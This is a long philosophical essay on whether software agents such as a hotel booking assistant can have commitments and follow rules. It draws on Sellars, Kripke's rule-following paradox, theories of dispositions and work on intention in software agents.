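# Can AI systems have expectations, commitments and norms?

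## What it would take for a machine to commit itself

A commitment is a status that makes its holder answerable for a claim or an action, whatever the holder is later inclined to do. People take on commitments when they assert things, make promises or sign contracts, and they hold one another to them. Whether a computer program can take on a commitment is a question for philosophers of language and software designers, and it became a practical question once firms let programs answer customers in ordinary sentences. Suppose a guest writes to a hotel to ask about a room, and the hotel's booking assistant replies, "Room 12 is free, and I will hold it until six."

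Suppose a hotel desk messages a guest, "Room 12 is free. I will hold it until six." The first sentence is a claim, and if someone is asleep in the room, it is wrong and needs correcting. The second is most naturally read as a promise. If the desk gives the room to someone else at five, correcting the sentence won't fix the problem, because the fault is in what the hotel did. "I will" can also introduce a forecast ("I will probably be late") or a plan that the speaker remains free to drop. But a guest who cancels her other booking because of the message has taken it as a promise.

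Three claims about this assistant can each be true without the others: it will probably hold the room, others may hold it to its word, and it holds itself to its word.

Saying that the program will probably hold the room ascribes a disposition to it, meaning a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. We can describe this disposition with conditionals. If a second guest asked for Room 12 at half past four, the program would offer Room 14. If the first guest wrote at a quarter to six to say that her train was late, the program would still hold the room for her. An engineer can check such conditionals with a thousand simulated bookings. The behaviour's counterfactual robustness is the degree to which it would stay the same if the circumstances varied. A guest who relies only on this disposition has a predictive expectation that the room will be there. If the room is gone,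 she made a bad forecast and has no complaint against anyone.

A guest who holds the assistant to its word expects the room *of* somebody, and if it is gone, somebody is at fault. This normative expectation can survive very poor odds. One may expect of a careless clerk that he keep the room and at the same time predict that he will forget. Her expectation is a normative attitude, which means taking oneself or another to have a commitment or an entitlement. A normative status is actually having one, and attitude and status can come apart. A guest who misreads "Room 12" as "Room 21" takes the hotel to owe her a room that it does not owe, while a hotel whose whole staff has forgotten the message still owes her Room 12. (Whether the party at fault could be the program, or only the hotel that installed it, is a further matter.)

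Entitlement is the right to make a claim or take an action, usually because one has adequate reasons. There is a reason behind "Room 12 is free" if the assistant's reply drew on the reservation table, but not if the program produced the sentence only because such sentences tend to follow such questions, even if the room happens to be free. One can have a commitment without the entitlement. A clerk who promises a room that a colleague rented out an hour earlier is not entitled to make that promise, but he still owes the guest something because he made it.

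For the assistant, holding itself to its word would mean having a normative attitude towards itself. It would have to treat the message it sent at noon as a reason for what it does at five, and count letting the room go as its own mistake. A database lock that blocks a second booking secures the room for the guest without that attitude. The attitude also doesn't guarantee that the assistant will keep its word, since people who take their promises seriously still break some of them.

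Tests of behaviour are direct evidence only of whether the assistant will probably hold the room. Much of the dispute about machines is over whether enough such tests would also settle the other questions. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave an influential argument that they would not. He starts with what makes a remark about a colour an expression of knowledge, rather than with promises.

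### Knowledge and the space of reasons

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, three lectures he gave in London in March 1956, Sellars attacked the idea that empirical knowledge rests on self-justifying episodes of awareness that presuppose no other knowledge. He therefore needed a different account of what gives a simple observation report its authority. His example is a person who looks at something green and says "This is green."

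Sellars considers a proposal he calls the "thermometer view", following its critic H. H. Price. On this purely dispositional account, the report "This is green" expresses knowledge if it manifests a tendency to say those words when, and only when, one is looking at a green object in standard conditions. A report needs authority, and Sellars grants that a reliable tendency supplies a kind of authority, since anyone who knows of the tendency can infer from the report that a green object is there. A community may reasonably encourage its members to report in that way. But the person who makes the report must also recognise its authority, and Sellars calls this requirement the decisive hurdle. She must know that her saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of green things. To know this, she needs the concept of making such a report and some idea of what the standard conditions are.

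An assistant that prints "Room 12 is free" when, and only when, the reservation table shows no booking is reliable in the way a good thermometer is. A guest can infer from its output that the room is free. Sellars would also ask whether the assistant understands why its output deserves belief, for example whether it knows that the desk updated the table at noon and that a table left untouched since yesterday would be weak evidence.

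In section 36 he concludes that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", that is, of "justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than to describe it empirically. The state may also have an empirical description, as a sound or a pattern of brain activity, but calling it knowledge credits the speaker with being able to answer the question "How do you know?"

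On this view, as O'Shea (2018) explains in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, a person who sees a red apple still does not infer that it is red. Her judgement is a trained response to the apple, and it counts as knowledge because she could give a supporting inference if asked. O'Shea also notes that Sellars requires the speaker herself to know that she is reliable, whereas Robert Brandom, the philosopher who built most on this part of Sellars's work, allows somebody else to vouch for her. If Brandom is right, a guest or a manager who knows the booking system could supply what the assistant lacks.

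Sellars saw that his requirement looks circular. A speaker can know something by observation only if she already knows that her reports are reliable, but she seems to have to learn that by observation too. He replies that she must now know that her past reports matched the facts, and must now remember those facts, but need not have known them at the time. Her early utterances of "This is green" sounded just like her later ones but did not yet express knowledge. So on his account a speaker who has real knowledge may have started with mere verbal habits, and starting that way does not by itself count against a machine.

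### Why more conditionals do not help

Sellars makes a broader claim much earlier in the lectures, in section 5. Some of his opponents hoped to analyse facts about knowledge into other facts, about experience or behaviour. He calls it "a radical mistake" to think that such an analysis could be complete, however "lavish a sprinkling of subjunctives and hypotheticals" it contained. He compares the mistake to the "naturalistic fallacy" in ethics, the supposed error of defining what is good in terms of natural facts such as what people desire.

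The reference to subjunctives brings in dispositions, because we state dispositions with subjunctives, such as "if someone struck the glass, it would break". A dispositional account of the assistant would be a long list of such statements. Suppose that the program releases held rooms whenever weekend demand passes a certain level. A complete list would then include "if demand passed that level, the program would release Room 12". The list would describe the program correctly, but nothing in it would mark the release as a breach. We could add that if the guest complained, the program would print an apology and the manager would refund her. Those are further facts about what would happen, and they leave open whether anyone owed her an apology.

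A determined opponent will reply that owing an apology is only a matter of how guests, managers and courts are disposed to react. Sellars does not answer this in section 5, where he says he will not press the point yet. In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, John McDowell treats the claim as promissory and connects it with the remark in section 36. The comparison with ethics will also persuade only those who already think that the naturalistic fallacy is a fallacy. But Sellars does establish that anyone who offers the assistant's reliability in holding rooms as proof that it has committed itself must explain how the commitment follows from the reliability.

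Sellars's claim covers only knowledge. Extending it to promises is a further step, though a small one, since he himself draws the parallel with ethics. The claim is also about analysis and does not address what a speaker is made of. O'Shea stresses that Sellars's motives were naturalistic throughout, so Sellars sees a speaker in the space of reasons as a wholly natural creature, and his argument gives no reason to exclude something just for being a machine.

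Sellars also thought that dispositions mattered. In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) says it would be absurd to credit someone with saying "It is not raining" if that person could be disposed to say "It is raining and it is not raining" when serious and when the weather mattered a good deal. Speakers must mostly avoid such contradictions to say anything at all. An assistant prone to write "Room 12 is free and Room 12 is taken" to a guest who needs to know would hardly be making claims about the room. Commitment therefore requires regular behaviour of this kind, though no amount of it is sufficient.

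### Conforming, obeying and pattern-governed behaviour

Sellars had already found a problem, in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), with the natural idea that if regular behaviour is not enough, a speaker must understand the rules that apply to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* lists this essay, with the 1956 lectures, among those that laid the groundwork of his system.

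The essay starts from the thesis that learning a language is learning to obey the rules for using its expressions. Obeying a rule, in the full sense, means acting because of the rule, which requires understanding it. But understanding a rule requires already having a language. Akagi (2009) notes in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* that this threatens a regress, since a child could learn her first language only if she already had another in which to understand its rules, and could learn that one only if she had yet another.

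It does not help to say that the child's behavior merely happens to fit the rules, because far too many things fit rules in that way. Sellars remarks in the 1956 lectures that if following a rule meant only exhibiting a uniformity, lightning and thunder would be following a rule.

Sellars's solution is what he calls pattern-governed behaviour. Behaviour is pattern-governed when it has its pattern because something has selected for it, strengthening the tendency to produce the pattern and weakening the tendency to depart from it. The creature need not intend the pattern or be aware of it. Sellars's model is the dance with which bees guide one another to food. Bees dance as they do because dances of that shape brought earlier generations to food, not because they are following instructions. Akagi contrasts this with a falling body, which accelerates at a constant rate. Nothing has selected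 for that pattern, and the body cannot fall incorrectly.

The hotel might have a rule against giving a held room to anyone else. If nobody else asks for Room 12 all afternoon, the desk conforms to the rule by luck. A clerk obeys the rule if she has read it, sees the hold and turns a second guest away because of the rule. A program might turn the second guest away because its developers kept adjusting it until it did. Like the bees, it conforms to the rule neither by luck nor by obeying it.

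Language models seem to fit the same description, at least in outline. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to continue text and usually train further on human or automated feedback. This training strengthens some tendencies and weakens others, but the pattern it has selected is less clear than it is with bees. A model trained on the writing of people who keep promises, and then on the approval of people who read its replies, may have learned to hold rooms or only to write like someone who was going to hold one.

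### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

The example of bees can show how behaviour comes to have a pattern without anyone understanding a rule, but it does not explain how a speaker comes to be *correct*. To explain that, Sellars needed a second kind of rule. He had already insisted in 1956 that "not all ought is ought to do". Sellars (1969), in *Language as thought and as communication*, developed this into a distinction between rules of action, which specify what an agent ought to do, and rules of criticism, which specify how things ought to be.

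Akagi reports two of his examples of how things ought to be: clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour, and one ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved. A clock cannot act on its rule, and in a way neither can the person, because people cannot feel sympathy on request. Both cases still differ from a falling stone, because there is a right and a wrong way for things to be, and one can criticise what falls short, such as a clock that strikes at ten past.

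A rule about how things ought to be usually implies a rule about what somebody ought to do. If the clock ought to strike on the quarter hour, its keeper ought to wind and regulate it. In the 1974 essay, Sellars applies this to the teaching of language. Parents reason that a child ought to respond to red things with "This is red", and that they therefore ought to do whatever is likely to bring this about. In his words, "Trainees conform to ought-to-be's because trainers obey corresponding ought-to-do's". The parents already have the understanding that the regress seemed to require of the child. This stops the regress for the child but doesn't explain how the first speakers managed without trainers.

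He sorts the behaviour that trainers instil into three kinds of transition. A speaker responds in words to things around her, moves from some sentences to others that follow from them, and acts on sentences such as "I will now raise my hand". The assistant's message has a counterpart for each. An empty row in the table leads the program to "Room 12 is free", from which it can go on to "Room 12 is available tonight", and "I will hold it until six" leads to a hold in the database. If the developers have done all this well, there is a correct way for the assistant to behave, and there are people who follow rules in making sure that it does. It does not yet follow that the assistant is bound by anything. It may still be like the clock, and the fault for a lost room may lie wholly with the people who maintain the assistant.

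Children start near the same place. At first, Sellars says, a child makes noises that sound like words, and adults call them words only "by courtesy and anticipation". Once she has the hang of how the noises function, she is really saying things, though still without grasping the rules. Later she can also talk about talk, criticising what other people say and then what she says herself, and in the end she can train herself. This last stage corresponds to holding oneself to one's word.

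Sellars denies that by then she has gone from merely exhibiting patterns to obeying rules whenever she speaks. He imagines Jones, who passes from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men", and Smith, who reflects that he is entitled to the first sentence and therefore to the second, and so states it. Only Jones is inferring, because Smith is deliberating about what he may say. Perceiving, inferring and willing remain pattern-governed even in the most accomplished adult, and so does the ability to criticise oneself, which people acquire by the same sort of training.

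On Sellars's account, everyone's replies are the product of training, so the fact that an assistant's replies are too cannot show that it makes no claims. The assistant would differ from a person if it lacked the later abilities to treat its own message as something that can be wrong, to say why, and to change course because of it. A program can print "I was mistaken about Room 12," but Sellars's account leaves open whether, for a given program, this is self-criticism or only loosely called that.

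The account also works better for "Room 12 is free" than for the promise. Akagi's example of a rule of action is that one ought to keep a promise one has made, but Akagi doubts that a promise someone keeps unintentionally really counts as unkept. If Akagi is right to doubt this, a database lock could keep the assistant's promise for it, but the assistant would still have to have made one. Sellars says little about how a promise is made. He takes thinking out loud as the basic kind of speech and expressly separates it from acts directed at other people. He also follows the philosopher Gilbert Harman in treating communication and promising as matters for different levels of theory. Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what his moves and transitions are, and that he leaves communication between people unexplained. This gap is serious for a promise, because the step from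 "I will hold it until six" to a hold in the database leaves out the guest, who is the one entitled to complain if the room is gone.

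## Can dispositions fix the rule a machine follows?

The assistant's promise to hold Room 12 until six has a definite content, and a program that releases the room at two has not done what the message described. But suppose the hotel's booking system stores the length of each hold, in minutes, as an eight-bit number, which can be no larger than 255. A hold from noon to six lasts 360 minutes. The system keeps only the last eight binary digits of 360, which make 104, so it releases the room at 1.44 p.m., and it will do the same tomorrow. An engineer would call this a bug. Someone who knew only the system's behaviour could report just as accurately that it follows, without error, a slightly odd rule under which 256 minutes count as zero.

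Sellars denied that facts about dispositions could constitute facts about what someone is justified in saying. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke set out an argument that dispositions do not even determine which rule a speaker is following. If the argument is right, even a thousand simulated bookings would not determine what would count as the program breaking its word. Kripke presents it as Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, without endorsing it.

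### Plus and quus

Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because the rule she has been following all along is "quaddition":

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done so far fits both addition and quaddition. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. He questions whether she has meant addition by "plus", which would make 125 the answer that accords with her past use of the word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains that he is asking whether any fact makes it true that she meant addition, not how she can be sure that she did. He grants her a perfect memory and lets her cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind. If she still can't find one that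 makes it true, he concludes that there is no such fact.

She might cite an instruction to add x and y by counting out x marbles and y marbles, pushing the heaps together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which agrees with counting only for small heaps. The instruction is made of words too, so the sceptic can reinterpret it in the same way. An engineer faces the same problem if they defend the booking system by pointing to a comment in its source code, "hold for the requested time".

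According to the dispositional answer, her meaning addition consists in what she would have done. For example, if anyone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, she would have said 125. Kripke has three objections to this view.

Nobody is disposed to answer every addition problem, because most numbers are so long that a person would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can therefore redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for numbers too long for her to handle, and her dispositions will fit both functions. Kripke rejects the reply that she would give the sum if she had a bigger brain and a longer life. He says we have no idea what a person with such a brain would do; she might go mad, or start to quadd. And if we stipulate that she would carry out her intention to *add*, we have assumed what the disposition was meant to explain.

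People also have dispositions to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means a strange function for which 28 is the right answer, and he has made no mistake.

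Kripke's remaining objection would apply even to a creature with infinite dispositions and no tendency to make mistakes. A disposition concerns what the creature *will* answer, whereas the fact that it meant addition bears on what it *should* answer. Kripke writes that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." He thought that almost all the objections to the dispositional account came down to this one.

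### The adder that returns 44

Machines look like a better case for dispositions, since we can open them up and test them. A chip that adds two eight-bit numbers, for example, has eight identical stages in a row. Each stage receives one binary digit from each number and a carry from the previous stage, and outputs one digit of the answer and a carry for the next stage. In binary, 200 is 11001000 and 100 is 01100100. Their sum, 300, is 100101100, which has nine digits. The chip has only eight output wires, so it loses the last carry and outputs 00101100, which is 44.

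When a sum exceeds 255, an 8-bit adder's output could be a failed addition or a correct addition modulo 256, in the way that a clock adds modulo 12 when it shows two o'clock five hours after nine. Kripke's speaker could always meet a new sum, but the adder has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. An engineer could try them all and have a complete table of the adder's responses under ordinary conditions, and the table would still fit at least three descriptions.

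| What the chip computes, on this reading | 200 + 100 | Wrong answers in 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of two numbers from 0 to 255 | Wrong, since 300 is the sum | 32,640 |
| The sum modulo 256 | Right | 0 |
| The sum of two numbers from −128 to 127 | Right, since the input is really −56 + 100 | 16,384 |

The last reading is how computers ordinarily represent negative numbers. Patterns that would otherwise stand for numbers from 128 upwards stand for those numbers minus 256, so the pattern for 200 means −56. The output 44 is then correct, but 100 + 100 gives the wrong answer, −56.

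We can't identify the rule a machine follows by choosing the reading with the fewest mistakes, because every machine has a reading with no mistakes, which just lists whatever the machine does. If the chip's lowest output wire burns out and always gives 0, the chip will perfectly compute "the sum modulo 256, rounded down to an even number". If we always choose such a reading, we can't distinguish a working machine from a broken one. Robert Brandom makes a similar argument against the view that following a norm is just behaving regularly. Smith is in the same position as the chip, except that he drops every carry and the chip drops only the last.

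Kripke discusses machines separately, briefly in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* and again in lectures in 1984. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) is based on a transcript of one of these lectures, in which Kripke speaks for himself and not for Wittgenstein. He criticizes the theory that having a mind means running the right program. Such a theory has to explain what makes a physical object run one program and not another.

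Kripke argues that we can't define running a multiplication program as giving the product whenever the object doesn't malfunction, because malfunctioning is not a physical property. Burgess calls this the most crucial point in the discussion. An object malfunctions when it fails to do what it should, and physics doesn't determine what an object should do. There may be a physical fact about whether an object malfunctions *considered as an implementation of program T*, and another about whether it malfunctions considered as an implementation of T′, but we need to know which program to consider it as running before we can tell which fact is relevant. Burgess's example of an alternative to multiplication is "nultiplication", which gives the product for inputs below some number larger than the count of particles in the visible universe, and zero otherwise.

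We seldom notice the difficulty with manufactured objects, because we know what somebody made them for. *Functions From Regulation* (2004) says that a stapler that won't staple is defective because someone designed it to staple. Similarly, 44 is an overflow error if the adder's designer wanted ordinary sums but had only eight wires to work with, and the right answer if she wanted clock arithmetic. Kripke points out that a designer might even have wanted to exploit melting wires and slipping gears, in which case the machine I call broken is doing what she intended. If the same chip had fallen from the sky, we could not tell by examining it whether it was working correctly.

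So there is usually a fact about what an adder should return, but it is a fact about people. Kripke's sceptic would then ask what makes it true that the *designer* meant addition. Even if we grant that people mean things, the machine's rule still comes from them. This account works less well for a language model. Its engineers chose the training data and the training method, but nobody gave the finished network a rule for the word "hold". The hotel's purpose in installing the assistant may be enough to call the early release a fault, but it does not show which rule, if any, the network acquired in training.

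### Finks, masks and interference

A defender of dispositions might say that the adder has a disposition to give sums, and that the missing ninth wire stops this disposition from showing. We talk about ordinary objects the same way when we say that a glass in a padded box is still fragile.

On the simplest theory, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this the simple conditional analysis and lists apparent counterexamples. C. B. Martin (1994) imagined a dead electrical wire attached to an "electro-fink", a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it live. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the analysis implies that the wire is disposed to conduct, even though it is dead. The device can also work in reverse,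 switching off a live wire at the moment of contact. The wire then has the disposition, but the conditional is false.

A hotel's booking system could also contain a fink. Suppose the booking program has no tendency to respect holds, but whenever a second guest asks for a held room, a monitor replaces the program in time with one that has that tendency. Every simulated booking would be handled correctly, and the tester would credit the original program with a disposition it lacks.

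A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect, as padding does for the glass. David Lewis (1997) tried to repair the analysis. In his version, x is disposed to do M in circumstances C if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and x kept B for long enough, C and B together would cause x to do M. This deals with finks, because the live wire has an intrinsic property that would produce a current if left alone, and the dead wire doesn't. It doesn't deal with masks, because the padded glass keeps its molecular structure and still doesn't break. Lewis responded by specifying the circumstances more precisely, so that the glass is disposed to break when struck *without padding*. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen argue similarly and conclude that the simple analysis was right, provided we say exactly which disposition we mean.

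The adder has a specific disposition to output 44 as it stands, and another, equally real, to output 300 if a ninth wire is attached to the last carry. We say that padding masks a glass's fragility because we have already decided that the padding is not part of the glass. To call the missing wire a mask, we would have to decide that the chip should have had one.

### What robustness measures

The same problem arises when we try to measure counterfactual robustness. We have to specify a behaviour, a range of circumstances and a weight for each circumstance. If the weights are equal, robustness is the fraction of circumstances in the range in which the system would behave that way.

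Suppose the behaviour is "returns the sum", taking the inputs as numbers from 0 to 255. The adder's robustness is 100 per cent over pairs whose sum is at most 255, but 50.2 per cent over all pairs. If the behaviour is instead "returns the sum modulo 256", the robustness is 100 per cent over all pairs. These figures are for a chip at room temperature, and they would drop if the range included chips at 300 degrees. An engineer excludes chips that hot because they aren't working properly. But then she has used a standard of proper working to choose the conditions for testing whether the chip works.

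She can correctly reply that robustness within a range stated in degrees and volts is a physical fact. But she has already relied on a norm in deciding to treat heat as interference and the missing wire as part of the chip. She can't draw that line by excluding whatever is rare, since sums above 255 are common and a badly made chip may fail most of the time. Similarly, a hotel that excludes busy weekends from its tests as abnormal load may find that the program never drops a hold.

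Some choices of range don't assume a norm. A guest who only wants to know whether she will find the room free on Tuesday can weight each circumstance by how likely it is on Tuesday, without any view about what the program ought to do. Her robustness figure is then a forecast and supports a predictive expectation, but she can't use it to determine whether losing the room would be a malfunction, let alone a broken promise.

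### Longer dispositions and real powers

Simon Blackburn (1984) answered the point about finitude by observing that ordinary dispositions also cover infinitely many cases. There are infinitely many places where a glass could break, including places near Alpha Centauri that no glass will ever reach. He suggested that, in the same way, a person's answer to a sum too long for her to finish is the one she would reach by repeating procedures she is already disposed to use.

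The adder fits this idea well. Each stage handles only eight combinations of digits, and the chip is made by repeating that stage. With a ninth stage, it would give 300 for 200 + 100. Paul Boghossian (2015) objects that a glass near Alpha Centauri would be the same kind of glass, whereas a person who could add extremely large numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude that she already has the ability to be world champion. Likewise, a nine-stage adder is a different chip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also argues that using a procedure is already following a rule, so Blackburn can't assume that the person uses one. And the chip's procedure could equally be "add, then drop the last carry", which would never give 300 however many times we repeated it.

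In "Rules and Powers" (1998), John Heil and C. B. Martin trace the problem to the conditional analysis of dispositions. They hold that a disposition is a real feature of an object, fully present even when nothing brings it out, and that a finite object can be ready for an endless variety of manifestations. A person who fails to answer a long sum may therefore still have the disposition to add. This seems right about the adder's last stage, which generates a carry even though no wire takes it anywhere. It considerably weakens the objection from finitude. But the stage has that power whether the designer left out the ninth wire to save money or because she wanted clock arithmetic. Even if we knew all of the chip's powers, and so everything it was ready to do, we still wouldn't know whether 44 was a mistake.

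Lewis also suggested, in 1983, that when what we do fits two rules, we mean the more natural one. Adding is more natural than quadding because quadding is "worse by a disjunction", since it tells you to do one thing with small numbers and something else with large ones. This would rule out quus. It helps much less with the adder, where the rivals are ordinary addition and addition modulo 256, because mathematicians regard both as well-behaved operations. Disputes about real machines tend to involve rules of this kind.

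Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the usual account of physical computation needs to be extended only slightly to answer Kripke's charge of circularity. If he is right, we can say without circularity that the adder computes addition modulo 256. But if we match its patterns to numbers differently, it may also compute, by the same account, ordinary sums that fall between −128 and 127. Someone has to choose between these interpretations before the adder's answer to 100 + 100 can be right or wrong.

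### Selection and normal conditions

Ruth Millikan replies in "Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox" (1990) that evolutionary history can fix the rule an animal follows. A male hoverfly chases a female by turning through an angle that depends on how her image moves across his eye. No fly has thought about this rule, and a damaged fly may be disposed to break it. On Millikan's account, following the rule is still the fly's biological purpose, because his ancestors caught mates and left descendants by conforming to it. A fly can therefore go wrong by a standard that no one intended. This account improves on those based only on present dispositions, and it fits Sellars's example of the bees.

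Applying Millikan's account to the adder means asking which effect of the earlier chips explains why manufacturers kept making them. If buyers put them in timers that rely on the count starting again after 255, the purpose is addition modulo 256, and 44 is correct. If buyers put them in shop tills and the totals never reached 256, ordinary addition and addition modulo 256 fit every success equally well. Millikan would look for the rule that *explains* the successes. This rules out quus, since the clause about answering 5 explained nothing, but it doesn't obviously rule out either of the two rules for the adder. Her account also means that behaviour doesn't settle which rule a chip follows, because two chips with exactly the same dispositions could have different histories, and only one of them would be in error.

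Jared Warren (2020) still explains meaning in terms of dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that Jones means addition if she has a stable disposition to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal when nothing, such as drink, exhaustion or a mind-altering gas, interferes with her general cognitive functioning. Her disposition is stable when the proportion of other answers becomes vanishingly small as she answers more questions.

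Applied to the adder, this view implies that the chip adds modulo 256 and has made no mistake. When cool and at the right voltage, it returns 44 for 200 + 100 every time, and on randomly chosen inputs nearly half its answers will always differ from the ordinary sum. Some engineers would accept that conclusion, but they would be less happy with the further implication that a chip that left the factory with a dead output wire is also flawless. The only obvious way to avoid that implication is to define normal conditions for a chip as the conditions in which it works as designed.

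The encyclopedia raises a similar objection about people. Jones might give the sum every time and yet mean some other function, in which case she would be constantly wrong. To exclude this, Warren would have to include her meaning addition in his normal conditions. He could fairly answer that the objection assumes what he denies, that someone can mean one function while being stably disposed to compute another. Smith's case is harder for him to dismiss. If Smith is sober and rested and still drops every carry, Warren must say either that Smith doesn't mean addition or that something is interfering with him, and it's hard to identify anything as interference except by the fact that it makes him add badly.

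### Is there an "ought" to explain?

Some philosophers think Kripke asked for too much. Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi accept that a meaningful word applies correctly to some things and incorrectly to others, but deny that this puts speakers under any obligation. For example, a clerk who knows that Room 12 is free might tell an unpleasant guest that it's taken. His sentence is false, so in one sense he has applied "taken" incorrectly. But he hasn't failed in any duty about how to use the word, and he could hardly have lied without using it with its usual meaning. He did wrong by deceiving the guest. Kripke's wording gives this view some support, since he says that I should answer 125 *if I intend to accord with my past meaning*, which makes the "should" depend on what I intend.

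If they are right, a dispositional account need not find an obligation inside the meaning of "plus". It still has to pick out addition from the other functions that fit, so finitude and error remain problems, including for the adder. Their view also doesn't help anyone who hopes to reduce a promise to dispositions, because the promise itself creates an obligation. A guest who finds Room 12 occupied at two o'clock complains that somebody ought to have kept the room, not that the assistant misused the word "six".

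Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about a speaker makes her mean one thing rather than another. One can reject this and still accept the case against dispositions. McDowell, for instance, thinks the paradox arises only if we suppose that a speaker must interpret whatever she has in mind before she can follow it. The solution Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact about the individual. We may say that someone means addition when her answers agree with ours in enough cases, and we correct her when they don't. On this view, 44 is a mistake when the people who use the chip treat it as one. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) also appeals to linguistic norms and to how people's understanding converges as they interact. It takes the paradox as a warning against confusing a formal model of language with language itself.

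### Neural networks and longer sums

The argument now also applies to artificial neural networks, which learn from finitely many examples and sometimes go wrong just past them. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) opens with quus and observes that a network trained on lists of up to 20 items may well fail on a list of 20,000. In response, it defines a class of functions that extend from short lists to long ones in a predictable way. Reversing a list is an example, because deleting an item and then reversing the rest gives the same result as reversing the whole list and then deleting that item. A symmetry like this narrows down the ways of going on, much as Lewis hoped naturalness would, and it is precisely defined. But someone has to decide that the task has the symmetry, because the examples alone don't settle that.

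Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument directly to language models. They consider the reply that a trained network has something like a disposition, since it assigns probabilities to the next word even in contexts it has never seen. They answer with Kripke's regress, asking what shows that this is a *plus* disposition and not a *quus* disposition. In their addition tests, models were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some of them considerably, but none eliminated the collapse.

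Kripke's argument does not predict the collapse, although Barman and colleagues describe it as what the plus/quus problem predicts. The argument would apply equally to a network that got every tested sum right, because some variant of quus would fit that record too. By ordinary standards of evidence, the collapse does show that these models lacked the disposition to add longer numbers. The eight-bit adder is a counterexample to Barman and colleagues' further suggestion that a system which had really learned the rule would get worse gradually, as its memory or precision ran out. It gets every sum up to 255 right and every sum from 256 on wrong, but if its designer wanted ordinary sums, it is still an adder and just has too few wires for the larger ones.

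Their reply to the appeal to shared practice is more persuasive. People hold a speaker to a rule by continuing to correct her, while a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". The hotel's assistant is not quite in either position. Guests complain when a room is released early, and the manager can have the timer repaired, so the timer is subject to continuing correction. With the timer, though, only the hotel's staff take the complaint as a reason to change something.

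## Intention and commitment in software agents, 1971 to 2017

Engineers began to speak of what programs believe and intend without waiting for an answer to Kripke. This is convenient because "the assistant thinks Room 12 is taken" is much shorter than a description of the code. From 1971 onwards philosophers offered reasons for taking such talk seriously, and by 1990 computer scientists had defined intention and commitment for machines in formal logic. These definitions let us ask exactly what a program has when it has a commitment in the engineers' sense, and whether that commitment gives a guest grounds for complaint.

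### Describing a program as a believer

In "Intentional Systems" (1971), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett considers how to predict a computer's next move in a chess game. During play, it is more practical to assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will make the most sensible move than to work from its circuits or its program. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argues that to have beliefs and desires is simply to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. A lectern doesn't qualify, because we can predict that it will stay where it is without crediting it with a desire to do so.

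A guest can take the intentional stance towards the hotel's assistant. If she assumes that it wants to keep Room 12 for her, she will correctly predict that it offers the next guest Room 14. But if its timer cannot count past 255 minutes, it will release her room at 1.44 p.m., which she will not predict because no sensible agent with that goal would do so. Dennett would then have her fall back on the design stance and look for a fault in the program. The intentional stance involves a norm, since she predicts what a rational system *ought* to do with the information it has. But when the prediction fails, the stance requires only that she find a better description of the system.

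The computer scientist John McCarthy set a similar standard for engineers. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel 2005) quotes him as saying that we may ascribe a mental state to a machine when doing so "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". This standard is harder to meet than it looks. "The clerk intends to hold Room 12" implies that the clerk will turn other guests away, and the assistant may do the same. But if the sentence also implies that the clerk would feel awkward about letting the first guest down, the assistant may not meet the standard.

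In "A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief" (2002), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that to believe something is to match the stereotype for that belief, which is a set of dispositions, closely enough. Someone who believes that Room 12 is free is disposed to say so, to infer that a guest could sleep there tonight, and to feel surprised on finding a stranger in the bed. People often have some of these dispositions and lack others, in which case it is neither quite true nor quite false that they believe it. An assistant that says the right things and draws the right inferences, but feels nothing, would be an in-between case. Schwitzgebel's account is about belief, though, and a promise needs something more like intention.

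### Plans that resist reconsideration

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is a separate state with its own role, whereas many philosophers had treated it as a combination of beliefs and desires. A hotel clerk may want to keep Room 12 for the first guest and also want the extra money from a second one. Once he intends to keep it, he has settled the matter. He then normally looks for means, such as putting a note on the key, and rules out options that conflict with his plan, such as offering Room 12 to a tour party. He also normally doesn't reconsider each time someone calls, unless something important has changed.

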